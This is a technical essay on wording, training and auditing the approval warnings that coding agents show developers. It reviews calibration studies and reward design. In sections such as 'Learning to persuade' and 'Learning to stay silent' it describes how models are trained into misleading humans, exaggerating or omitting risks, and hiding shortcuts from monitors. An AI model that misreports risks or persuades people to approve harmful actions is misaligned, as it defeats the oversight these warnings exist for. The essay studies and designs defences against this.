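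An unrequested command to erase the user's home directory would normally meet all three. The shop's migration does not meet the first while its target database is unknown, so the prompt should help the developer identify the database.

Even a strongly worded prompt should usually let the user continue. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that if Chrome blocked infected sites completely, determined people might switch off its protection or open the site in another browser. Users of coding agents have already switched off unwanted prompts.

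The same argument does not justify steering people towards approval. If an action is so likely to be safe that people should approve it without understanding it, the agent's maker can let it run without asking for approval.

### Phrases to delete or verify

The table applies this evidence to approval prompts. Nobody has tested these exact phrases in an agent, and the rules about routine actions, the agent's needs and the user's request are inferences.

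| Phrase | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I would like to run this migration." | Delete "I would like to" and name the action. | "We would like" lowered approvals of phone permissions without saying anything about the risk. |
| "See the documentation for more information." | Delete it and state the relevant fact. | A similar sentence made people feel better informed, and few people open explanatory links. |
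| "This is a routine migration." | Delete it. | People already tend to dismiss warnings about familiar things, and a routine script can run on the wrong database. |
| "In accordance with established data-handling procedures…" | Delete it. | Formal language may make people more willing to comply, whether or not the action is safe. |
| "I need this to finish your task." | Delete it and say what will remain undone if the user denies the action. | The agent's need for access is not evidence that the action is safe. |
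| "No customer data will leave this computer." | Allow it only if software blocks the command from sending data. | An unproven guarantee raised approvals more than any other phrase in the permission study. |
| "You can undo this." | Allow it only if software has confirmed a working backup, and state the repair time and any loss. | A reminder that people could change their choice raised approvals, but withdrawing access does not restore deleted data. |
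| "You asked for this." | Allow it only if software can quote the request from the conversation. | The agent may have misunderstood what the user wanted. |
| "We strongly recommend that you deny this." | Allow it only if a separate check with a good record supports it and denial is safe. | Strong steering can increase denials of harmless actions as well as harmful ones. |

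## Training an agent to word its warnings

An agent's developer can delete a misleading phrase with a simple rule, but the agent still has to judge how likely a loss is and explain it. Training can improve both the judgment and the explanation. How much training an agent needs depends on how well language models already express uncertainty.

### How well models do now

The best models can already choose a suitable phrase for a known probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models sets of 100 probabilities, like those a forecasting system might produce, for events such as floods and allergic reactions. The models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the firmness of the forecast, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". A score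 of 1 meant a model used every phrase and always gave stronger phrases to higher numbers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. The next best, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and a small DeepSeek model scored 0.18. No model scored above 0.40 for firmness, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers. GPT-5.4's firmness score rose to 0.57 with a different measure, so the exact figure means little, but even the higher score was far below its score for likelihood. Telling the models the exact likelihood and firmness didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

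Software can add the phrase that describes likelihood, using the scale suggested earlier. The agent still has to estimate the probability, and models are worse at that.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used hedges consistently. They measured a model's confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted it. They averaged each model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given phrase, such as "I think". That average was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on questions from a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26.

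An agent could therefore use "probably" for one level of risk when it deletes files and a very different level when it sends data over a network. The phrases also differed little from each other. Most models ranked them in a similar order across sets of questions, but largely because statements with no hedge ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan excluded those statements, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B (where 1 means the same order every time) fell from 0.88 to 0.27. An agent that chose its own phrases might have only two distinct levels, hedged and unhedged.

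Instructions help some models. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure made it much better at sounding surer of right answers than of wrong ones. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-5's barely improved, from 0.50 to 0.53. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. All these studies tested questions or forecasts, so they don't show how well an agent judges the danger of its own commands.

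### Matching the model's confidence or matching the facts

A hedge can match how consistently the model gives an answer, which researchers call faithfulness, or how often the answer is right, which is calibration. For a single statement, the usual score is:

faithfulness = 1 − |how certain the statement sounds − how consistently the model makes it|

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured faithfulness in 16 models, giving each level of confidence equal weight in the score. Without special instructions, the models averaged about 0.5 or less, where 0.5 is the score a model would get if its tone were unrelated to its confidence. Prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence improved scores by up to 61%. But when Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models, the phrases became even harder to tell apart.

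Improving calibration can reduce faithfulness. GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on one set of questions fell from 0.57 to 0.13 when Liu and colleagues added a method designed to match its confidence to the facts.

Approval prompts need calibration because a prompt can faithfully report the agent's conclusion and still be wrong. Suppose an old note in the project leads the shop's agent to conclude, 20 times out of 20, that a migration will run on the test copy. The agent then writes "This will only change the test copy", but the migration runs on the live database and the developer loses the delivery notes. Asking the agent the same question repeatedly can reveal uncertainty, as when it names the live database in six tries out of 20. To find out how often its consistent answers are wrong, developers have to check them against real outcomes.

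### A training procedure

No published study appears to have trained an agent's warnings on how accurately people approve its actions. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have tested separately, mostly on trivia questions:

1. Gather actions with known outcomes. Trial runs in sealed copies of real projects, like Caper's, can supply them. Every harmful action should have a harmless twin.
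2. Have the agent estimate the chance of harm before it sees the outcome, and train it to make those estimates match the results.
3. Have software attach the phrase for that chance from a fixed scale.
4. Show the complete warning to a reader, who approves or denies the action.
5. Reward the agent according to what the reader's decision would have cost.

The mix of actions in the first step affects the estimates in the second. If half the training actions are harmful but only 1% of real ones are, the agent will greatly overestimate the danger. The correction is:

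real odds = training odds × (real base odds ÷ training base odds)

An action that the agent rates as 90% likely to be harmful has training odds of 9 to 1. Harmful actions make up half of the training examples but only 1% of real actions, so the real odds are 9 to 99, a chance of about 8%. On the scale suggested earlier, the warning's wording would change from "probably" to "a chance".

A sealed copy can show that a migration erased a column, but not whether the shop still needed that column. People have to use the original request to label those cases, and they will sometimes disagree.

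### Teaching a fixed set of phrases

A model can learn to add the phrase itself, so software doesn't have to attach it. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, took ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how well each answer agreed with the others. A second model then worked the matching phrase, one of nine from "impossible" to "certain", into each answer. Training on these answers raised the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised it to 0.58.

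The improvement carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. A different set of phrases worked equally well, so an agent's maker can choose the phrases that readers understand best.

The method needs no correct answers, which saves the expense of collecting them, but Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. Some of the trained model's answers are also worded oddly. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley, although he was its best guess. In an approval prompt, "It is unlikely that this is the test copy" would leave the developer to infer the danger.

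*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* provides a small program that estimates how confident a sentence sounds, which can be used to check what a model has learned. Its typical error was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5, and it runs at almost no cost. However, the researchers had discarded ratings far from the average, so the test left out much of the disagreement between readers.

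### Scoring what the reader believes

A model can also learn from how its text affects readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a text well calibrated if readers who rely on it make forecasts that come true as often as those readers expect.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they had the model write many paragraphs about the same topic, and another model merged these into one paragraph that stated how often each claim appeared. Training on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". In the second stage, a simulated reader used Llama's text to answer a related question with probabilities, and Llama received this reward:

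reward = ln(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

The reward is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest expected reward by leading the reader to the true probability. Vague text loses points because the reader stays unsure, and overconfident text loses many more when it is wrong. In tests with human readers, calibration was better than with models trained only to be correct, and accuracy was similar. The benefit extended to science questions and biographies, which the model had not been trained on.

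Ideally, Band and colleagues would have rewarded the model for the results of people's real decisions, but those results are hard to trace to a paragraph someone read. They are easier to trace to an approval prompt, because the person decides seconds after the warning and a trial run can often show the outcome.

### Scoring what the reader does

The closest precedent for training on decisions is Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*. They had a model, Mistral-7B, write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model acted as a listener and accepted or rejected each one. To make the listener judge the tone, they removed the answer itself from the text. They then trained the first model to prefer some outcomes to others. Translated to approvals, the order is:

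correct approval = correct denial > needless denial > unsafe approval

Five people then judged answers from the model before and after training. The table leaves out questions to which they already knew the answer.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32 of 42 | 6 of 37 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| After training | 17 of 41 | 7 of 37 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

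People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher d′) and readier to reject answers in general (lower c). With so few questions, the margin of error for the rise in d′ is about as large as the rise itself. The trained model's results may also have improved because it declined to answer more often. In an automatic test, it gave no answer to 25% of questions, up from less than 1%.

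The listener's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after training on both correctness and the listener's reaction than after training on correctness alone. In the automatic test, the score for this separation was 0.54 before training, 0.58 after training on correctness alone and 0.74 after training on both.

This method would need two changes to work for approval prompts. The reader should see the whole warning, because the facts matter more than the tone. The training should also measure how bad each mistake is, because the ranking only treats an unsafe approval as worse than a needless denial. Without that measure, an agent can't learn that losing a temporary file and losing a customer table deserve different warnings.

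### Why a reward for approvals fails

Rewarding an agent when users approve its actions is tempting because product logs already record those approvals.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions. Twelve look risky to it, and eight of those are harmful. The other 88 look safe, and two of those are harmful. Readers deny 90% of actions with a "will" warning and 20% of those with a "may" warning. The penalty is 10 points for an unsafe approval and 1 point for a needless denial.

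| | Always "may" | Always "will" | "Will" if risky, "may" if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approvals | 8 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Needless denials | 18 | 81 | 20.8 |
| **Total cost** | **98** | **91** | **44.8** |
| Actions approved | 80 | 10 | 71.6 |
| Harmful actions denied | 2 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 18 | 76.8 |

Rewarding the agent for approvals would train it to write "may" every time, because that gets 80 approvals, compared with about 72 for graded wording. Rewarding it for stopping harmful actions would train it to write "will" every time. Graded wording results in less than half the loss of either, because it is the only one that helps readers tell harmful actions from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 1.4 compared with 0 for the other two.

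If training rewarded correct decisions and treated all errors alike, the graded wording would score only slightly higher, at 76.8 against 74. Training is noisy, so an agent might not pick up such a small difference. Counting an unsafe approval as ten times worse than other errors makes the difference much easier to learn.

A warning that an action "will" cause harm would be false for four of the 12 risky actions. When two-thirds of the actions in a group are harmful, a real agent should write "will probably", and its maker would have to measure how often readers deny actions whose warnings use that phrase.

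### Rewarded exaggeration

Even a reward based on the right costs can teach an agent to exaggerate. With the costs above, the reader should deny any action with more than about a 9% chance of harm. Suppose the agent is considering an action with a 15% chance.

| Wording | Expected cost of the reader's decision | Expected forecast reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Will", which readers take to mean 99% | 0.9 | −3.9 |
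| "May", which readers take to mean 40% | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| "A 15% chance" | Unknown | −0.4 |

Warning that a harm "will" happen leads to the decision with the lower expected loss, so a reward based only on decisions favours that wording, even though the harm would happen only 15% of the time. The reward that Band and colleagues used penalises "will" heavily because it misleads the reader about how likely the harm is.

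Exaggeration would also stop working, because people who saw "will" turn out false that often would begin to ignore it, as students in the alarm experiments did. An agent trained with a simulated reader that always denies 90% of actions with "will" warnings would never learn this.

It therefore makes sense to keep the likelihood phrase out of the agent's control, as in the third step of the procedure. The agent can learn its probability estimates from outcomes, with a proper scoring rule. A reward for good decisions can then shape the rest of the warning, such as which fact comes first and which quick check it suggests.

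### Learning to persuade

Training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well with an automated imitation of human judges. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

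| What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that imitated judges of the same task would accept | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers that users of a chatbot comparison site would prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The trained models invented more believable statistics and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests people wrote to check them. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

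These were small models from 2023, and people judged the answers under time limits. But a developer at an approval prompt usually spends far less than three minutes, and an agent trained on approvals would have the same incentive. The shop's agent might learn that developers approve more often when it mentions a successful trial on the test copy. The trial happened, but it doesn't show which database the migration will change.

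When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and became more accurate. This supports rewarding an agent for the outcomes of decisions. But the agent could still gain from persuading people to approve harmful actions if the labels miss some harms. For example, if the trial run records deleted files but not leaked data, every leak will count as harmless, and the agent will earn points for persuading people to approve it.

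### Fitting a simulated reader

Human readers are too slow to judge every warning in training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues needed judgements of 100,000 answers. People typically took 33 seconds to decide when shown Hossain and colleagues' consequence statements, and at that rate 100,000 judgements would take more than 900 hours. Simulated readers are much faster, but an agent can learn to exploit the ways they differ from people.

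In the trivia experiment, the share of right answers that the simulated listener accepted fell from 76% to 55% after training, while the share that human readers accepted hardly changed, from 84% to 81%. The simulation was too pessimistic in this case. A simulation could as easily be too optimistic. For example, if the simulated listener denied every action whose warning contained the word "irreversible", the agent would learn to add that word, which might have little effect on a tired developer.

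Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalising their model for writing text too different from what it wrote before the second stage of training. They also checked the results with human readers, whose forecasts closely matched the simulated ones. An agent's maker could go further by training with several simulated readers, holding another back for testing, and regularly updating them all with people's real decisions. Some of the simulated readers should approve without reading, since many people do.

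Training with a realistic reader can still fail if the reward is wrong. In the programming experiment, the automatic judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. Training against the judge still produced programs that misled people, because it rewarded them for passing the judge's tests rather than for being correct.

### Learning to stay silent

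An agent may also learn to leave a risk out of its warning. Google describes a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

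This is only an analogy, because a warning is written for the user and private reasoning is not. But an agent that loses points whenever it states a risk has a similar incentive. Its maker might deduct points for false alarms, for example, or for warnings that lead users to deny an action, and the agent can avoid both deductions by not warning at all. Ordinary training on human feedback may already discourage warnings. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite research that attributes models' overconfidence partly to feedback that penalised hedging.

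It is sometimes better for the agent to give no warning. In the example with 100 actions, suppose readers approve everything that has no warning. Dropping the "may" warning from the 88 safe-looking actions would reduce the total penalty by about 13 points, because it would prevent 17 needless denials and add only 0.4 unsafe approvals. If the penalty for an unsafe approval were 100 points instead of 10, dropping the warnings would increase the total penalty by about 23 points.

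Failing to warn about the 12 risky actions is a bad mistake, because each warning saves 5.7 points on average. To prevent warning fatigue, the agent's maker could subtract a small penalty from the agent's score for every warning, and the agent would still warn about these 12. If the penalty rose above 5.7 points, the agent would do best by never warning.

The reward should count the harm from actions that had no warning. Software can also compare each warning with the action's recorded effects and deduct points for any serious effect the warning left out. Scoring the reader's forecast helps too, because the reader has to give a probability even when the agent didn't mention the risk.

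The agent's private reasoning may show what its warning omits. If the shop's agent notes that it can't tell which database it is using but tells the developer that the migration is safe, the agent's maker should investigate. Penalising the agent for that note could teach it to stop writing such notes, which would make later omissions harder to find.

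## Auditing the warnings

Warnings that worked in training can fail once people use the agent. Real projects may differ from the training examples, a new version of the model may estimate risk differently, and readers get tired. The agent's maker therefore has to keep checking that harm is as common as each phrase implies, that the wording helps people decide, and that people still notice danger in their daily work.

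### Checking phrases against outcomes

The simplest audit groups past warnings by phrase and counts how often the stated loss happened. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 983 scan reports on adults with suspected appendicitis. The table adds 95% confidence intervals to the paper's counts.

| Wording of the report | Reports | Appendicitis | Share |
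|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, such as "normal appendix" | 479 | 4 | 0.8% (0.3–2.1%) |
| Indeterminate, such as "possible" or "probable" | 152 | 54 | 36% (28–43%) |
| Positive, such as "likely" or "consistent with appendicitis" | 352 | 335 | 95% (92–97%) |

The three groups differ clearly, but each mixes several phrases. Reports that used "likely" are grouped with reports that simply said "appendicitis", so "likely" on its own may have been right much less than 95% of the time. An agent's auditor should count each phrase separately.

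Counting outcomes separately for each phrase can show that a phrase is misleading. Christopher and Ku (2018), in *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms*, compared pathologists' reports on the lymph nodes of dogs and cats with later tissue examinations. "Possible" diagnoses were right in 13 of 15 cases (interval 62–96%), and "probable" ones in 33 of 43 (62–87%). The intervals overlap too much to show which phrase was stronger, but "possible" was clearly too weak for diagnoses that were usually right. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* defines "possible" as a chance of about 50%.

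Suppose the shop's agent attached "likely" to 40 actions that ran, and harm followed 12 of them, or 30%. The Wilson method, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its statistics handbook, gives this interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of actions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the interval runs from 18% to 45%. People take "likely" to mean about 66%, and NATO defines it as 60–90%. The whole interval is below both, so the agent appears to exaggerate the risk when it says "likely".

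The simpler textbook interval, based on a normal curve, works badly with small counts. If harm followed all 15 uses of a phrase, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 80% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Phrases for very low or very high risks need the most data. If none of 40 "small chance" warnings came true, the interval would still reach 9%, above the 5% limit on the scale suggested earlier. Bringing the upper end down to 5% would take 73 warnings with no harm. Confirming that "will" is right at least 99% of the time would take 381 warnings, all of them correct. The auditor should also check a random sample of actions that had no warning, since the agent may have missed their risks.

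The auditor also has to decide what counts as harm. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, a model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured severity, from overwriting a scratch file (0) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that reviewers could separate requested deletions from unwanted ones.

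Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the review covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, so these figures don't show how common harm is overall. Similarly, an auditor who counted only reported incidents couldn't tell how often warnings are true overall, because nearly every warning in the sample would be true.

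### The missing outcomes of denied actions

A denied action never runs, so nobody sees whether it would have caused harm. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are available. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which arises when the patients who get the definitive test differ from those who don't. Similarly, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy across all applicants.

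The 40 "likely" warnings in the example were all for actions that developers approved. Suppose developers also denied 60 actions whose warnings had the same phrase, and the auditor later ran those actions in a sealed copy of the project.

| Actions with a "likely" warning | Total | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Denied, then replayed | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% (50–69%) |

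"Likely" now looks accurate. It seemed exaggerated because developers had denied 48 of the 60 harmful actions, so most of the actions that ran were harmless. The better people are at picking out harmful actions, the more exaggerated the warnings will look in the log. An auditor who responded by softening "likely" would make the warning less accurate. Without the replays, the true share of harmful actions could be anywhere from 12% to 72%, depending on how many of the denied actions were harmful.

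Replay can be quick. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built to run commands in a sealed copy, added about 1.5 seconds for each blocked command. It records attempted network connections and the files the program read before each attempt, so it can reveal an attempted leak without letting data out. The auditor needs a snapshot of the project from the moment of denial, because the project will soon change.

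Experts can estimate the outcomes of actions that a sandbox can't reproduce, such as changes to a remote database. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for 2,497 patients who had suffered cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn or another fatal event occurred. Three to five experts independently estimated each patient's chances.

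Shen and colleagues treated these estimates as informed opinions and scored them separately from known outcomes. They warn against assuming that none of these patients would have recovered, because a model trained on that assumption mostly learns to predict when doctors stop treatment. Similarly, an auditor who counted every denied action as harmful would measure developers' caution. Experts should judge denied actions without knowing what the developer decided, and the audit should report their estimates in a separate row.

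If a phrase is still inaccurate after these corrections, the maker has to change how the agent uses it. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats each phrase as a range of probabilities and calculates how often a writer should replace it with another. For example, a radiologist might need to change 30% of uses of "likely" to "maybe". Choosing that 30% at random would improve the average match between words and outcomes, but readers would then learn less about each case from the phrase. The maker can avoid this problem by correcting the agent's probability estimates instead.

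### Swapping one wording for another

An accurate phrase may not help anyone decide. To test this, an auditor can show people the same actions and facts with different wording, then compare d′ and c for each version. Every harmful action should be paired with a closely matched harmless one, as in training.

Yan's experiment on agents that exceed their authority is a useful template for testing the wording of warnings. All participants judged the same actions, in one of two set orders. Yan registered in advance the rules for excluding participants, which prevents a researcher from dropping people because of their answers. At the end, participants said whether they were happy with each action that had run. A wording test should also ask about denied actions, since people may regret a needless denial.

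To compare "may" with "will", an auditor can randomly assign one of the two words to each action's warning. A graded scale is useful only if the reader sees how its phrases vary, so to test one, the auditor should show each person either the scale or a single wording throughout.

The result should cause alarm if d′ falls, or if it stays the same when the maker expected the new wording to inform people.

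The number of decisions each wording needs is roughly:

decisions = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares denied with the old and new wordings. The constant gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change, at the usual 5% significance level. The first starting point in the table is close to the result for the shortest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, and the second is close to the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The last row uses a similar calculation for d′.

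| Change to detect | Decisions needed per wording |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions denied rise from 45% to 60% | About 170 harmful |
| Harmful actions denied rise from 14% to 20% | About 610 harmful |
| Harmless actions denied rise from 8% to 15% | About 320 harmless |
| d′ rises from 1.3 to 1.7, with harmless denials at 8% | About 540 harmful and 540 harmless |

A study large enough to detect a rise in denials can therefore be far too small to show that people have become better judges.

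These figures assume that every decision comes from a different person. Six decisions by one person contain less information than six by different people, because someone cautious will tend to deny all six. The required number grows by this factor:

1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation between one person's decisions

If each person judges six harmful actions and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2. Each wording then needs 340 decisions instead of 170, which takes 57 people.

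Hossain and colleagues had only 120 decisions about harmful actions per prompt. The unsafe approval rate was 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the consequence statement. Reliably detecting a difference that large would take about 455 independent decisions per prompt, or about 910 if the factor were 2. Adding people doesn't make up for having too few scenarios, because a wording that works for a dozen actions may fail for others.

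### Planted tests in live use

A wording test recruits people for a short session, so it can't show how they will respond after months of real prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills and attention the task requires. It proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, and watching for other signs of declining attention. The paper doesn't test these proposals.

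| What to track | Result that should cause alarm |
|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | People miss more of them |
| Review time | It falls while approval rates stay the same, or it doesn't rise for more complex work |
| Disagreement with the agent | It declines over time or as the work gets more complex |
| Requests for more information | People don't ask for more when the stakes rise |
| The agent's style | It becomes more confident or easier to skim as users tire |

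A fall in review time may only mean that people have become faster with practice. If they still catch as many planted errors, there is little cause for concern. If the catch rate falls too, they have probably stopped reading carefully.

An auditor would need about 100 planted tests early in sessions and 100 late to detect a fall in the catch rate as large as the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%. Testing the same people repeatedly would raise that number. The catch rate is therefore more useful for judging a team than an individual. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break takes little time, so one miss is enough to justify it, but retraining should depend on a pattern of misses.

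To track the agent's style, an auditor can score how certain its warnings sound. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models distort certainty when rewriting text, used a small language model to score sentences from radiology reports. The scorer seemed to match people's perceptions of certainty about as well as an average person. The auditor should compare warnings for actions of similar risk, since an agent may take riskier actions late in a task, when its user is also getting tired. Giving the agent the same set of actions every month would also show whether an update had changed its style.

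### Consent, workload and spotting the tests

Planted tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge people's performance. Employees are less able to refuse than the testers Anthropic hired, so they should know that tests occur, what the company records and who can see it. Reporting results only for teams would reduce the risk of misuse.

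Mitchell and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. The auditor should therefore also track denials of real actions that proved harmless in a replay, so that nobody can score well by denying everything.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median time for a consequence statement was 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 tests would take a team less than two hours, plus time to explain the results.

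Planted tests have a larger effect on behaviour. Suppose 1% of prompts concern harmful actions and the auditor adds planted tests until the share is 2%. With the costs used earlier, the best criterion for a reader with a d′ of 2 falls from 0.80 to 0.45. A reader who adjusts to the tests will deny too many real actions. The problem is worse under automatic review. In OpenAI's batch of 10,000 actions, only three reached a person, so a single planted test would make up a quarter of the prompts. Separate practice sessions may be better for teams that use automatic review.

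People may also learn to recognise the tests, for example because the file names look invented or the command has nothing to do with the task. Tests based on past near misses from the same project would be harder to spot. The auditor can ask people afterwards whether they suspected a test, and compare their decisions on tests with their decisions on real dangerous actions.

The greatest danger is that someone mistakes a real warning for a test and approves the action. The team needs a firm rule to answer every prompt as if it were real. The software must never run the planted command, and it should reveal the test immediately after the person answers.

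### Language models as stand-in readers

Testing warnings on people is slow, so an auditor may want language models to judge drafts first. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently models can behave from people. Five models reviewed another assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or failed exactly one, in which case a visible customer review always revealed the fault.

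The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its work. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have verified a particular criterion, and this claim was false when the recommendation broke that criterion. The table shows the combined results for cases where the customer reviews didn't name the restaurant they described.

| Assistant's account | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
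|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the added claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts made the models more likely to reject correct work, but barely changed how well they distinguished correct from faulty work (d′). However, the models rejected almost every faulty recommendation even without an account, so the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in detection. It also does not show whether a persuasive account could hide a less obvious fault.

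The extra rejections would be a serious drawback if faults were rare. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of faulty and correct recommendations, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 1% of recommendations were faulty, a missed fault would have to do about 1,500 times as much harm.

People in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues also became readier to deny when they saw fuller prompts, but they started with the opposite bias. They approved too readily with the short description (c = 0.75), while the models denied too readily even with no account (c = −0.94). A wording that corrected people's bias could therefore make the models' bias worse. Chen and colleagues didn't test people on the restaurant tasks, so their experiment can't show whether models predict human decisions.

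The effect also varied by model. Qwen3's rejection rate for correct work rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, but the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Auditors using different models could therefore reach different conclusions. Qwen3's own confidence wouldn't help them spot its errors, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

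Models were more useful for finding missing information. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the model's stated reason was that the customer review didn't make clear which restaurant it described. Adding the restaurant's name eliminated this complaint and some, but not all, of the wrongful rejections. A model could similarly flag a warning that mentions a backup without naming the database it covers. It could also compare a warning with the agent's log and flag any serious effect the warning omits.

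An auditor could use several models to reduce 20 draft wordings to two or three, then test those on people. The models' decisions are poor evidence about habituation or haste, because they aren't made after dozens of earlier prompts or under pressure to get back to other work. Before relying on models even for screening, the auditor should check whether they rank warnings that people have already judged in the same order as people did.

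Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 model judgements, which came from only 19 tasks, and each model received every prompt three times. Because these judgements were not independent of one another, the researchers based their margins of error on the differences between tasks.

### An audit record with invented numbers

All the results in this record are invented. They describe three months in which 40 developers used an agent with the scale suggested earlier. They are based on the assumptions that 1% of prompts concern harmful actions and that each mistake wastes as much time as before.

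| Check | Data | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" (99% or more) | 60 actions, 59 harmful | 98% (91–100%) | Too few to confirm; keep counting. |
| "Will probably" (50–99%) | 80 actions, 52 harmful | 65% (54–75%) | No change. |
| "A chance" (5–50%) | 200 actions, 44 harmful | 22% (17–28%) | No change. |
| "A small chance" (0.5–5%) | 300 actions, 27 harmful | 9% (6–13%) | **Alarm:** the phrase understates the risk. Correct the agent's estimates. |
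| No warning (under 0.5%) | Random sample of 500 actions, 1 harmful | 0.2% (0.04–1.1%) | Too few to confirm; enlarge the sample. |
| Denied actions | 230 of the 640 actions with warnings, all replayed | Included in the four phrase counts above | Keep saving snapshots. |
| Denied actions that couldn't be replayed | 30 more actions, three expert estimates each | Average estimated chance of harm: 35% | Keep separate from known outcomes. |
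| Wording swap | 200 people; 600 harmful and 600 harmless decisions per wording | Harmful denied: 45% to 60%. Harmless denied: 8% to 15%. d′: 1.3 for both. c: 0.77 to 0.39. | **Alarm:** people became more cautious but no better at judging. Reject the new wording, which would save about 7.5 hours per 1,000 prompts and waste 18. |
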